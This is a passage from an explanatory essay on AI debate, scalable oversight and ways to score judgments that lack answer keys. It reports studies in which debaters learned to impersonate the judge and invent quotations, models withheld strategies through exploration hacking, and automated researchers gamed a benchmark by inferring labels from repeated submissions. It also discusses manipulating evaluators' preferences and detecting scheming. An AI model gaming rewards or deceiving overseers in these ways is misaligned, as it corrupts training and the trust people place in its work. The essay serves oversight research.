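4. Researchers train an AI system to follow the revised instructions, using debate or another method of oversight.
5. The person looks back and judges whether the new instructions are better than the old ones.

The experiment succeeds if the person concludes that they had been mistaken at the start and now understand better what they want.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) develops a similar idea, using conversations with a language model to help people work out their values and express them to an AI system. It treats preferences as something people often form while reflecting, which would mean that the council's ideal preferences don't fully exist before that reflection.

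*Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of looking back:

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T)$$

Here *τ* is the course of events, and $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at the final time *T*. The score is high if the person would then prefer some readily available change to what happened, and low if they still endorse what happened. The score depends on when the person is asked. For example, a councillor might in 2030 regret paying for the wall, but in 2050 be grateful for it.

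A weakness of both versions is that the AI system can influence the later preferences people use to judge it. A system that manipulated the councillors into wanting whatever it had planned would get an excellent score.

When an audience member asked how anyone would know that the new instructions were better, Michael brought up this problem himself and said such manipulation was definitely possible. But he argued that anyone who thinks progress is possible must also believe that people are sometimes right when they say they have learned what they want. Researchers should therefore try to identify the conditions in which people are wrong about this, and design the process to avoid them. Asked separately about manipulation by debaters, he said the opponent has to point it out. The judge could also refuse to accept arguments from a debater who breaks agreed rules of good faith.

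This is a reasonable research plan, but researchers still need some idea of what counts as improvement to identify the cases where people are wrong about their own. Michael acknowledges that the work will require hypotheses about which ways of changing someone's preferences are justified.

Checking whether a change in moral views lasts can help only a little, because successful manipulation can last as long as a real insight. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) explains that a temporary change may mean people went along with an AI system in public without changing their minds. Its two studies therefore tested whether changes in moral views persist and whether they affect people's opinions of real policies.

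A better test might assign councillors at random to AI guides with opposite moral leanings. If councillors with different guides ended up with different instructions, the guides would be steering them. Similar instructions would be more reassuring, but only if the guides didn't share some other bias.

### What debate can still do for the sea wall

Debate can still help the council by resolving disagreements that only seem to be about values. Suppose Bob objects that the wall is unfair because poor families would pay for it. If Alice shows that the money would come from a tax on harbour businesses, and that the businesses would not pass the cost on, Bob's objection fails and the council doesn't have to decide how much fairness to the poor matters.

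It can also turn a vague conflict into a precise question. Suppose both debaters agree that building now instead of waiting would cost today's taxpayers $400 million and spare residents in 2100 an expected $2 billion of flood damage, because by 2040 houses will cover the best site. Building now is then worthwhile if the council counts a dollar of loss in 2100 as equal to at least 20 cents today:

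$$\frac{400 \text{ million}}{2{,}000 \text{ million}} = 0.20$$

Bob might reply that future residents will be richer and so better able to bear the loss. That is partly a factual claim. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year, people in 2100 will be about three times as rich as people today. If the council accepts that a dollar matters a third as much to someone three times as rich, the future damage counts as about $667 million, which is still more than the wall would cost. For Bob to win, the council would have to reduce that figure by more than another 40% solely because the victims live later.

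Alice and Bob may never agree on whether that is acceptable, but the council now knows what it is choosing. If it decides to wait, voters can see how little weight it gave future residents and object to that.

Debate can also expose inconsistent value judgments. Suppose the council spent $30 million last year on sealing an old chemical dump, which would otherwise have caused $40 million of harm in 2100. That decision made sense only if a dollar of loss in 2100 counts for at least 75 cents today. Alice can ask why the council won't now accept a value of 20 cents. The council could build the wall, admit that it spent too much on the dump, or argue that the cases differ because the city had buried the chemicals. It can't keep both judgments without explaining the difference, but the inconsistency doesn't determine which reply is right.

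People can sometimes recognise a bias without knowing the right answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an experiment in which researchers sent employers around 5,000 résumés, some with white-sounding names and others with African American-sounding names. The names affected how many replies the applicants received. People can see that the name should not matter even if they don't know whom an employer should hire, so the essay suggests testing whether a few steps of debate would reduce the bias.

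Debate is less suited to finding a compromise. The essay suggests that when a question depends on a disagreement between people, an AI system could look for an action that is reasonable whichever side is right. The city could buy the best site now for a small part of the wall's cost and decide later whether to build. People who care most about taxpayers and people who care most about future residents might both accept this. But Alice and Bob have each committed to an answer, and neither would be more likely to win by proposing the purchase, so the council would have to think of it or ask for a compromise.

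## Training AI systems on judgments that nobody can check

The city council would use a debate's verdict to decide about one wall, while an AI developer would use many thousands of verdicts as rewards to train a system that later gives advice without a debate. A judge's mistakes do more damage in training, because the system learns to repeat whatever the judge wrongly rewarded.

Proponents of debate care most about this use, because a developer with an answer key would not need a judge. Michael gives the example of an AI system that writes a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. People who don't understand the science can't tell whether one draft is better than another, so their feedback won't reliably improve the next one. The engineering study for the sea wall is one such report.

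### Training on a weaker model's verdicts

Most debate experiments so far used models that had not been trained to debate. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most direct test of what training does. They chose mathematics problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition, so they had an answer key. They used the key only to measure the results, not in the debate training.

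The model in training was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge solved about two-thirds of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and quickly overtook it, much as a new model might overtake the older one that supervises it.

Kenton and colleagues compared three sources of reward:

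- **Judge alone.** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
- **Debate.** Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a short critique, and the judge decides after reading both.
- **Answer key.** A program compares Alice's answer with the key, which shows roughly how well the model could do with perfect rewards.

The two debaters, Alice and Bob, are the same model with different instructions. The judge votes eight times on each solution, and each debater's reward is their share of the votes. If Alice gets six votes, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

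A rising reward could mean that Alice is solving more problems or that she is getting better at fooling the judge. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the key:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

*TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and *TN* is the number of wrong ones it rejects. *FP* is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and *FN* is the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

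For example, suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 65 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.63. Later it accepts 68 of the correct ones and 25 of the wrong ones. The judge now approves 93 solutions instead of 75, but the coefficient has fallen to 0.25, and Alice is no better at mathematics.

Training with the judge alone followed this pattern. The reward kept rising, the coefficient fell steadily, and after a while Alice's accuracy fell too. With debate, the coefficient held steady for much longer. Accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at these levels:

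| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The gain is only about 2 percentage points, but Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate really had the higher peak at 99.87%. They consider it more important that accuracy with debate then stayed near its peak instead of declining.

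Comparing peak accuracy favors the judge-only method, because a developer needs known correct answers to find the peak. A company training a system to write flood studies would see approval keep rising and would not know when to stop. Stopping late does little harm if accuracy holds steady after its peak.

Part of this stability may come from slower training. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter. Only about half of the training examples taught Alice to write solutions, and the rest trained Bob. Alice therefore had less opportunity to learn to fool the judge by any given step. A judge-only run at the same slow rate would help separate the effect of slower training from the effect of Bob.

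### What Alice and Bob learned

With the judge alone, Alice learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic. About 90% of her solutions contained this trick when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. She also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

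When Bob was there to object, Alice mostly avoided these tricks, although she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out the skipped steps and to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won him a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right. By the end he rarely did, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, because he earned reward only for votes against her. Once a critic always objects, the judge must rely on the content of the objection, since the fact that the critic objected is no longer informative.

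These results depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques that exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. With the 150-word limit, Bob was already using bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think a debater built on current models will probably learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless something restricts it.

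The limit also restricts honest critics. An engineer could point out an arithmetic slip in the sea-wall study in 150 words, but might need several pages to explain why the study's wave model does not suit the harbour.

According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge but got a different result. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of its problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. The two experiments also differed in their models, problems and training methods, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

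The judge's ability also mattered. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, so it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Bob began to bluff by inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accusing her of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. A quotation checker like the one Khan and colleagues used would have caught the invented quotations.

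Letting Alice reply to Bob brought her accuracy nearly back to its level in debates with the normal judge, where the extra turn had made no difference. Her replies were not especially well argued, since she too used capital letters and accusations.

### What would have to carry over from mathematics

For Kenton and colleagues, the most important open question is whether these benefits extend to subjects where nobody can verify the answer. One reason for doubt is a test in which they instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, though sometimes clumsily, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems about as well as usual. Kenton and colleagues suspect this happened because solving a problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

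That is encouraging for mathematics, where a judge can rework the steps and a wrong answer usually fails at one of them. It may not hold for forecasts of flood damage in 2100. If the council cannot tell a good forecast from a bad one, the easiest way for Alice to win may be to learn which forecasts the council likes.

Bob's quibbles may also become more effective. A mathematics problem usually has one sensible reading, so the judge could dismiss most complaints about its wording. In a dispute over the wall, questions about what counts as a flood or who counts as a future resident are reasonable, so the judge would find it harder to distinguish them from attempts to waste its attention.

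Another experiment suggests that knowing the answer may not be enough to convince a judge. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train Bob in two ways, with Alice's solutions held fixed. Bob learned to say accurately whether a solution was right when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes too noisy. An honest debater would probably have even more trouble on a question that the judge cannot work through itself.

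Solutions also count as correct in the accuracy figures if the final answer is right, even when the reasoning is bad. A study of the sea wall has no single final answer to check, and much of its value to the council is in the reasoning.

### A safety case that assumes good judgment

Buhl and colleagues limit their safety case for debate to a setting where some of these problems are smaller. In the version that UK AISI published, an AI company uses the system for its own research. Developers send a question to an offline data centre. The system works on it for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

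The questions concern AI research, such as how an AI agent should store information that it will need again, and leave out value judgments. The safety case rests on a chain of four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play the game about as well as possible.
2. When they play that well, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction *ε* of cases.
3. This fraction does not grow once the system is in use.
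4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

A developer could support the claim about good play by showing that further training brings little improvement. In the mathematics experiment, Alice and Bob seem to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training. But a plateau does not prove that they had found the best strategies, and Bob's success at classifying solutions suggests that he had abilities he was not using in the game.

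A debater could also deliberately avoid improving through exploration hacking, in which a model never tries certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, Bob might withhold a type of counterargument to keep people from learning about it. UK AISI has several ideas for detecting this but no reliable method. One idea is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking.

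The claim about mistakes depends on a protocol that stops debaters from winning with arguments whose flaws neither side can find, which prover-estimator debate is meant to do. It also depends on what UK AISI calls good human input, meaning that people's judgments, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough. The safety case therefore assumes that these judgments are reliable, which is most in doubt when nobody can check the answers. UK AISI limits the safety case to research questions partly because it expects people to have less systematic bias there.

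To keep the error rate from growing, the system would keep debating its answers and actions while in use, and developers would retrain it at intervals on the results. This works only in a low-stakes setting, where the few mistakes the system makes before the next retraining can do little damage. The sea wall decision would not meet this condition even if it involved no value judgments, because retraining the system would not undo a mistaken decision to build the wall.

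Low stakes also matter because *ε* is an average. An *ε* of 1% could mean one mistake in every hundred actions, or 99 perfect sessions followed by one in which every action is wrong. Resetting the data centre limits the damage one bad session can do.

UK AISI proposes running several debates about whether the final paper is true and using the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate helps against random mistakes but not against an error that the judge always misses.

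UK AISI says that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. It hopes that better techniques will help and that developers can combine debate with independent arguments.

### When the research itself is hard to judge

In a later paper from the same institute, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about research questions. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems does the research needed to make the next generation safe. The research ends in an estimate of the probability that the next system is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if none of the systems doing the research is scheming.

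They are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. This isn't always a problem, since people easily recognise a bus in a picture even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgment about it is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, safe model reveals about a much more capable one.

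The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they focus on different questions. Many of the research questions in the safety case are about something measurable, such as whether a technique makes a model forget what it should. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with what such measurements imply about safety. But a company that relies on automated research has to answer both kinds of question, and its judges are much worse at assessing the implications.

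Training can make the remaining errors harder to find. If developers reward AI systems for research that people approve of, the errors that survive will be those that people overlook. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an AI system might design a test for scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested.

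Even correct research can lead to a wrong conclusion if someone combines it badly. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely from a safe system as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety are 2¹⁰ to 1, so the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. After reading them, the developer should still think there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then

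$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 50\% \approx 5.1\%$$

That is about fifty times as high. A hundred more papers based on the same theory could not bring it below 5% unless they also made the theory more credible. This is a problem for UK AISI's hope of combining several arguments for safety, because the arguments help much less if they can all fail for the same reason.

Debate is poorly suited to finding evidence that has been counted more than once. It usually narrows a dispute to one faulty step, but here each paper may be sound within its stated uncertainty. Bob could object that Alice has counted the same evidence ten times, but the judge would then have to decide how much the papers overlap. Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing protocol handles this satisfactorily. Asking an AI system to pick the few most important papers would reduce the overlap, but people would then have to trust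 its choice.

They still think breaking a question into parts is useful if people judge the parts better than the whole. Whether that holds for AI safety research is an open question.

Scientists have often made wrong judgments and later corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to give up the idea. This error did little harm in the meantime, but a developer that wrongly judges an AI system safe may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

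Developers could instead train AI systems on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. For example, a model might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design new experiments to test whether another model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues object that without a way to evaluate the new experiments, nobody can measure whether the skill has carried over. The same objection applies to debate if developers adopt it for flood studies because it worked on mathematics.

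### AI researchers with a score to improve

AI systems have done very well at alignment research when a benchmark measures success. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. In the experiment it describes, nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran their own experiments and shared their findings. Their main task was to teach a model which of two chat replies people prefer.

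The agents' score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{new method} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{training on true labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within another five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The newsletter Import AI (2026) described this as automated research beating humans. The score is the same kind of fraction as the 45% in the mathematics experiment, but the two can't be compared because their baselines differ.

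The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others changed one answer in a set, resubmitted the set, and used the difference in score to work out the correct label. On programming tasks, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak supervisor unnecessary. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks.

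The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data that the agents had not used to develop it, so not all of the improvement came from tricks. Another method worked on the mathematics data but failed on the programming data. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading ideas with Anthropic's production training system and a larger model, performance improved by half a point, which could have been due to chance.

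Wen and colleagues conclude that designing good evaluations is replacing having and testing ideas as the main difficulty in alignment research. Designing an evaluation often requires the kind of judgment that concerns Bowkis and colleagues. If an AI system designs a flawed measure of safety, all the research that tries to improve scores on that measure will have the same flaw.

Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help with problems that have no score. Researchers could develop the method on problems with true labels and then use it on problems without them, but they would have to assume that it works as well on the unlabeled problems.

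### Disagreement about how hard the problem is

Researchers disagree widely about whether such methods can keep up with more capable systems. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about AI alignment, debated scalable oversight with Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligent systems to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. The two had agreed to raise a hand to show how strongly they disagreed with each other's statements, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

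Irving is nevertheless one of the researchers who warned about automated alignment, so he does not think that existing methods are enough. Paul Christiano, another inventor of debate, also has doubts. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. Christiano describes the hope that AI systems will work out the solution themselves. People would then have to judge whether the solution was right, and Bowkis and colleagues think they may get that judgment wrong without noticing.

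Better experiments could narrow part of this disagreement. In an online comment, Irving wrote that studies of scalable oversight since the original work on obfuscated arguments have been too weak to detect the problem. He wants more experiments with human participants and question sets that test whether a debater can win with an argument whose flaw its opponent cannot find.

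## Ways to score a debate without an answer key

The experiments Irving wants would need a way to tell a good verdict from a bad one. Without an answer key, researchers can compare a judge's verdict with the same judge's other verdicts or with other people's opinions. They can also build a simulated world and run it forward to see what happens.

### Looking for contradictions

If two answers cannot both be right, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this principle to test AI systems on tasks where people cannot check the answers. They had Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, evaluate chess positions before and after rotating or mirroring the board in ways that cannot affect who wins. Its evaluations usually stayed about the same, but occasionally its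 estimate of a player's winning chances changed by up to 69%. An AI model making bail decisions granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

The same principle works for forecasts. Suppose the council gives a 60% chance that the sea will rise by more than 4 centimetres by 2035, and on another day gives a 50% chance that it won't. These add up to 110%. If the council lowered both by 5 points, its total Brier score would improve whatever the sea does:

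| The council's two forecasts | Total score if the sea rises by more than 4 cm | Total score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.405 | 0.605 |

We can tell that the council made a mistake without waiting until 2035. But correcting it gains the council only 0.005, and the forecast may still be far off. If the true chance is 90%, a council could answer 55% and 45%, or even 5% and 95%, and be consistent but wrong, with the second forecast much worse than the first.

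In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten checks of this kind on AI forecasters. They based the threshold for failing on the example of giving 60% and 50% to an event and its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the check on an event and its negation more than half the time.

One of the most informative checks tested conditional forecasts. If the council sees a 50% chance that the ice sheets will change by 2040, and a 40% chance of a disastrous flood if they do, it has to put the chance of both at 20%. Violations of this rule correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores, which are higher for less accurate forecasts, at 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on one set the forecasters that failed it more often tended to be more accurate.

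Part of the correlation probably arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues corrected a model's contradictions, it became more consistent on the checks they had corrected for, but its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. A forecaster in training could also learn to pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question, without learning anything about the world. Paleka and colleagues suggest letting an adversary choose the checks, and Bob would be well suited to that role.

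### Swapping the debaters

The easiest check on a debate is to show the judge the same arguments in the opposite order. If the question has one right answer and the verdict changes, the judge was wrong in one of the two orders. Over both orders, this gives a minimum error rate:

$$\text{share of wrong verdicts} \ge \frac{\text{share of debates where the verdict changes}}{2}$$

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested AI judges on legal disputes. Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. If each dispute has one right outcome, these judges were wrong at least 5.5% to 29% of the time.

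The minimum error rate found by swapping the order of arguments can be close to the true error rate. In the study of little-known technologies by Carro and colleagues, Gemma, instructed to hold the true general belief, was right 94.8% of the time when the correct side argued first and 29.3% when it argued second. The order must therefore have changed Gemma's verdict in at least 65.5% of debates, so swapping it would have shown, without the answer key, that at least about 33% of the verdicts were wrong. The actual figure, calculated with the answer key, was about 38%. Gemma was right 77.0% of the time before any debate, so someone who tried only one order would have concluded either that debate greatly improved its accuracy or that debate greatly reduced it.

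A judge who ignores the debate and rules by prior belief will pass this check every time. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates on moral questions, the judge may often have ruled that way. Researchers would also have to check that a verdict changes when it should, for example when they remove one side's main argument.

Judges can favour a side for reasons other than order. In 60 debates described in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of AI models chose the side opposing the motion 71.7% of the time, although the researchers had tried to balance the topics. They based their main findings on the debaters' own confidence instead of the jury's decisions. When a model debates a copy of itself, each copy has a 50% chance of winning, so if both expect to win, the model is overconfident. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) tests the effects of speaking order and the sides' names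 separately, in debates about whether news items are real or fake.

On value questions, a contradiction doesn't always prove that somebody made a mistake. A council can prefer building to waiting, waiting to moving people, and moving people to building, even if each member's preferences are consistent. Fluri and colleagues assume that a right answer exists even if nobody knows it.

The effect of speaking order on value questions may also fade as a debate goes on. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral AI agent debated abortion, climate change and gun violence. Early on, all three leaned right if the Republican had spoken first and left if the Democrat had. By the closing remarks, the difference had mostly disappeared.

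### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Other methods score people by comparing their answers with one another's. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose the council asks a large panel of engineers whether the study of the sea wall is sound. The panel predicts that 75% will say yes, but only 60% do. Each answer's score is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

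$$\text{yes: } \ln\frac{0.60}{0.75} \approx -0.22 \qquad\qquad \text{no: } \ln\frac{0.40}{0.25} \approx 0.47$$

The minority gets the better score, which makes sense if flaws in such studies are hard to see. Suppose 90% of engineers would approve a sound study and 60% would approve a flawed one. Someone who thinks the study is equally likely to be sound or flawed will predict 75% approval. If only 60% approve, the study is probably flawed, even though most of the panel approved it.

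Engineers have a reason to answer honestly because each person's opinion is evidence of what others think. An engineer who finds the study sound should expect 78% approval, while one who finds a flaw should expect 66%. Each therefore expects their own answer to be more common than their colleagues predict. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

The argument assumes a large panel whose members start with the same beliefs and then form separate impressions. If they all learned from the same mistaken textbook, they might all say yes and predict that everyone will. The score would be ln(1/1) = 0, which gives no sign of the mistake. The method can even reward a false rumour if more people believe it than the others expected.

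Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* points out that people can use the method on almost any topic, including moral questions, because they never need to learn the true answer. But if "build now" is surprisingly popular because people underestimated how much their neighbours care about future residents, the council has learned about public opinion, not about what it owes those residents.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) turns the truth-serum score into a reward for training language models, to discourage them from telling users what they want to hear. The unknown quantity in its mathematical model is the distribution of answers across a population. Honest reports would reveal that distribution, but most of the population could still be wrong.

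### Predicting what others will say

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict someone else's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Suppose Alice and Bob answer a question separately, without debating. A weaker model, called the expert, estimates how likely Bob's answer is, then reads Alice's answer and estimates again:

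$$\text{Alice's score} = \ln \Pr(\text{Bob's answer} \mid \text{Alice's answer}) - \ln \Pr(\text{Bob's answer})$$

If the probability rises from 20% to 50%, Alice scores about 0.92. The reasoning is that someone who understands a problem can often help predict what others will say about it, including their mistakes, while a deceptive answer helps less.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with peer prediction, using no answer key and an expert model about one-sixtieth its size. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewarding the answers that a 7-billion-parameter judge preferred. A weak expert may help here because it can't work out the answer itself and has to rely on what it reads.

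The results were much worse on subjects closer to value questions. The correlation between models' scores and their accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In one test with four copies of a model, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored higher. The method handled deceivers better with a much smaller expert. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, so their method still needs a small answer key to start.

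In reciprocal scoring, people with good forecasting records predict another group's median forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues designed the method for questions that no outcome will settle (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). If each group expects the other to research carefully, the best way to match the other group's forecast is to research carefully too.

Two such groups could forecast flood damage both with and without the wall, though only one of these futures will happen. Karger and colleagues warn that ordinary conditional questions can be misleading here, because cities are more likely to build walls when they expect severe floods. Damage "if the city builds" could therefore be high even if walls work. To avoid this, they ask what would happen if a policy started immediately and everything else stayed the same. In 2020, they used this approach with two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters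 to rank US policies against COVID-19.

To test the method, they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures and oil prices, about three and a half weeks ahead. They offered some participants prizes for accuracy and others prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. In this table, a lower error is better:

| What earned a prize | Median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average |
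|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Luck | −0.34 |

The first two groups did about equally well, although the group rewarded for accuracy was slightly ahead on a second measure that used each person's full range of estimates. This is good evidence that trying to match a skilled panel encourages careful work. But the panel earned its reputation on questions that resolved fairly soon, and nobody has a comparable record on distant questions such as floods in 2100.

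Forecasters can also agree without doing any research. For example, they could all answer zero when asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Karger and colleagues show that including one forecaster whom everyone knows to be conscientious can prevent this, if the others expect careful research to lead them to the same answer as that forecaster.

Private knowledge is also a problem, because a harbour pilot who senses that the currents are changing would score better by ignoring the change if the other team doesn't know about it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. The chances would probably not be independent for 50 copies of one AI model.

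*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for judging how insightful an explanation is. The second use is closest to scoring a debate, because one group of judges could predict how another would rate Alice's arguments.

### Letting the last forecast stand in for the truth

In a self-resolving prediction market, people make forecasts one after another, and each can see the earlier ones. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose ending the market at random, with the same probability after every forecast. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If someone moves the forecast from *p* to *q* and the last forecast is *r*, that person earns

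$$r \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Suppose Alice moves the forecast from 50% to 60%. She earns about 0.06 if the last forecast is 70% and loses about 0.06 if it is 40%. The last few people get a flat fee, because too few others come after them for the final forecast to be a reliable standard for scoring them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that participants are perfectly rational, share the same starting beliefs and have independent evidence.

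There is little practical evidence for this. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an ordinary prediction market on scientific replications whose organisers eventually paid traders based on its final prices, because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected the replication results to determine their payments. The review is sceptical of ordinary markets that pay out on their own final price, because nothing outside the market anchors that price. Srinivasan and colleagues' design uses different payment rules, but they acknowledge that related mechanisms have rarely been tested, with mixed results.

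### When every judge has read the same debate

The methods that compare people's answers work best when people have partly separate evidence, but judges of the same debate have read the same arguments. If Alice misleads all the judges in the same way, their answers will agree and predict one another well, so these methods will reward them. In a self-resolving market, she could concentrate on persuading whoever is likely to answer last.

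Researchers could score each judge against people who had read a different debate on the same question, or none. This would help against a trick that worked in only one debate, but not if debaters had learned one that works on nearly everyone. It would also reward only the judges, so Alice would still be trying to win the verdict. Researchers would need another rule to make her reward depend on the judges' scores.

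### Simulated worlds

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoid relying on opinions by asking AI models about simulations: a city-building game, a strategy game and a model of an epidemic. They pause a simulation, give the AI model a written report of the simulation's state, and ask what will happen next. They then run the simulation forward from that point, usually 1,000 times, with different random events. If something happens in 700 of 1,000 runs, its true probability is about 70%.

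A forecast *f* can then be scored directly against the true probability *q*:

$$\text{excess Brier score} = (f-q)^2$$

With real outcomes, it took about 336 questions to distinguish Alice's forecast of 70% from Bob's 60%. In a simulated harbour where the true chance is 70%, Alice scores 0 and Bob scores 0.01 on a single question. Researchers can usually estimate the true chance to within 3 percentage points by replaying the simulation 1,000 times. They would still need many questions to learn who forecasts better in general, but they would no longer have to average out the luck of each outcome.

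Replays can also show what would have happened otherwise. Lee and colleagues simulated the epidemic with and without a vaccination campaign, and a council could do the same for a sea wall. The runs provide answers for both conditional forecasts, including distant ones, as long as the simulator covers them.

The 24 models tested were often poor forecasters. In the city, 17 beat a simple rule based on how often similar events happened in other cities, but none beat the equivalent rule in the strategy game. The models also overestimated the chance of rare events in the city, giving them average probabilities of 5% to 30% when the true average was 1.5%. Most of the models ran with little private reasoning, so these results may understate what they can do. They also saw only a summary of each world, so even an ideal forecaster could not always have matched the true probabilities.

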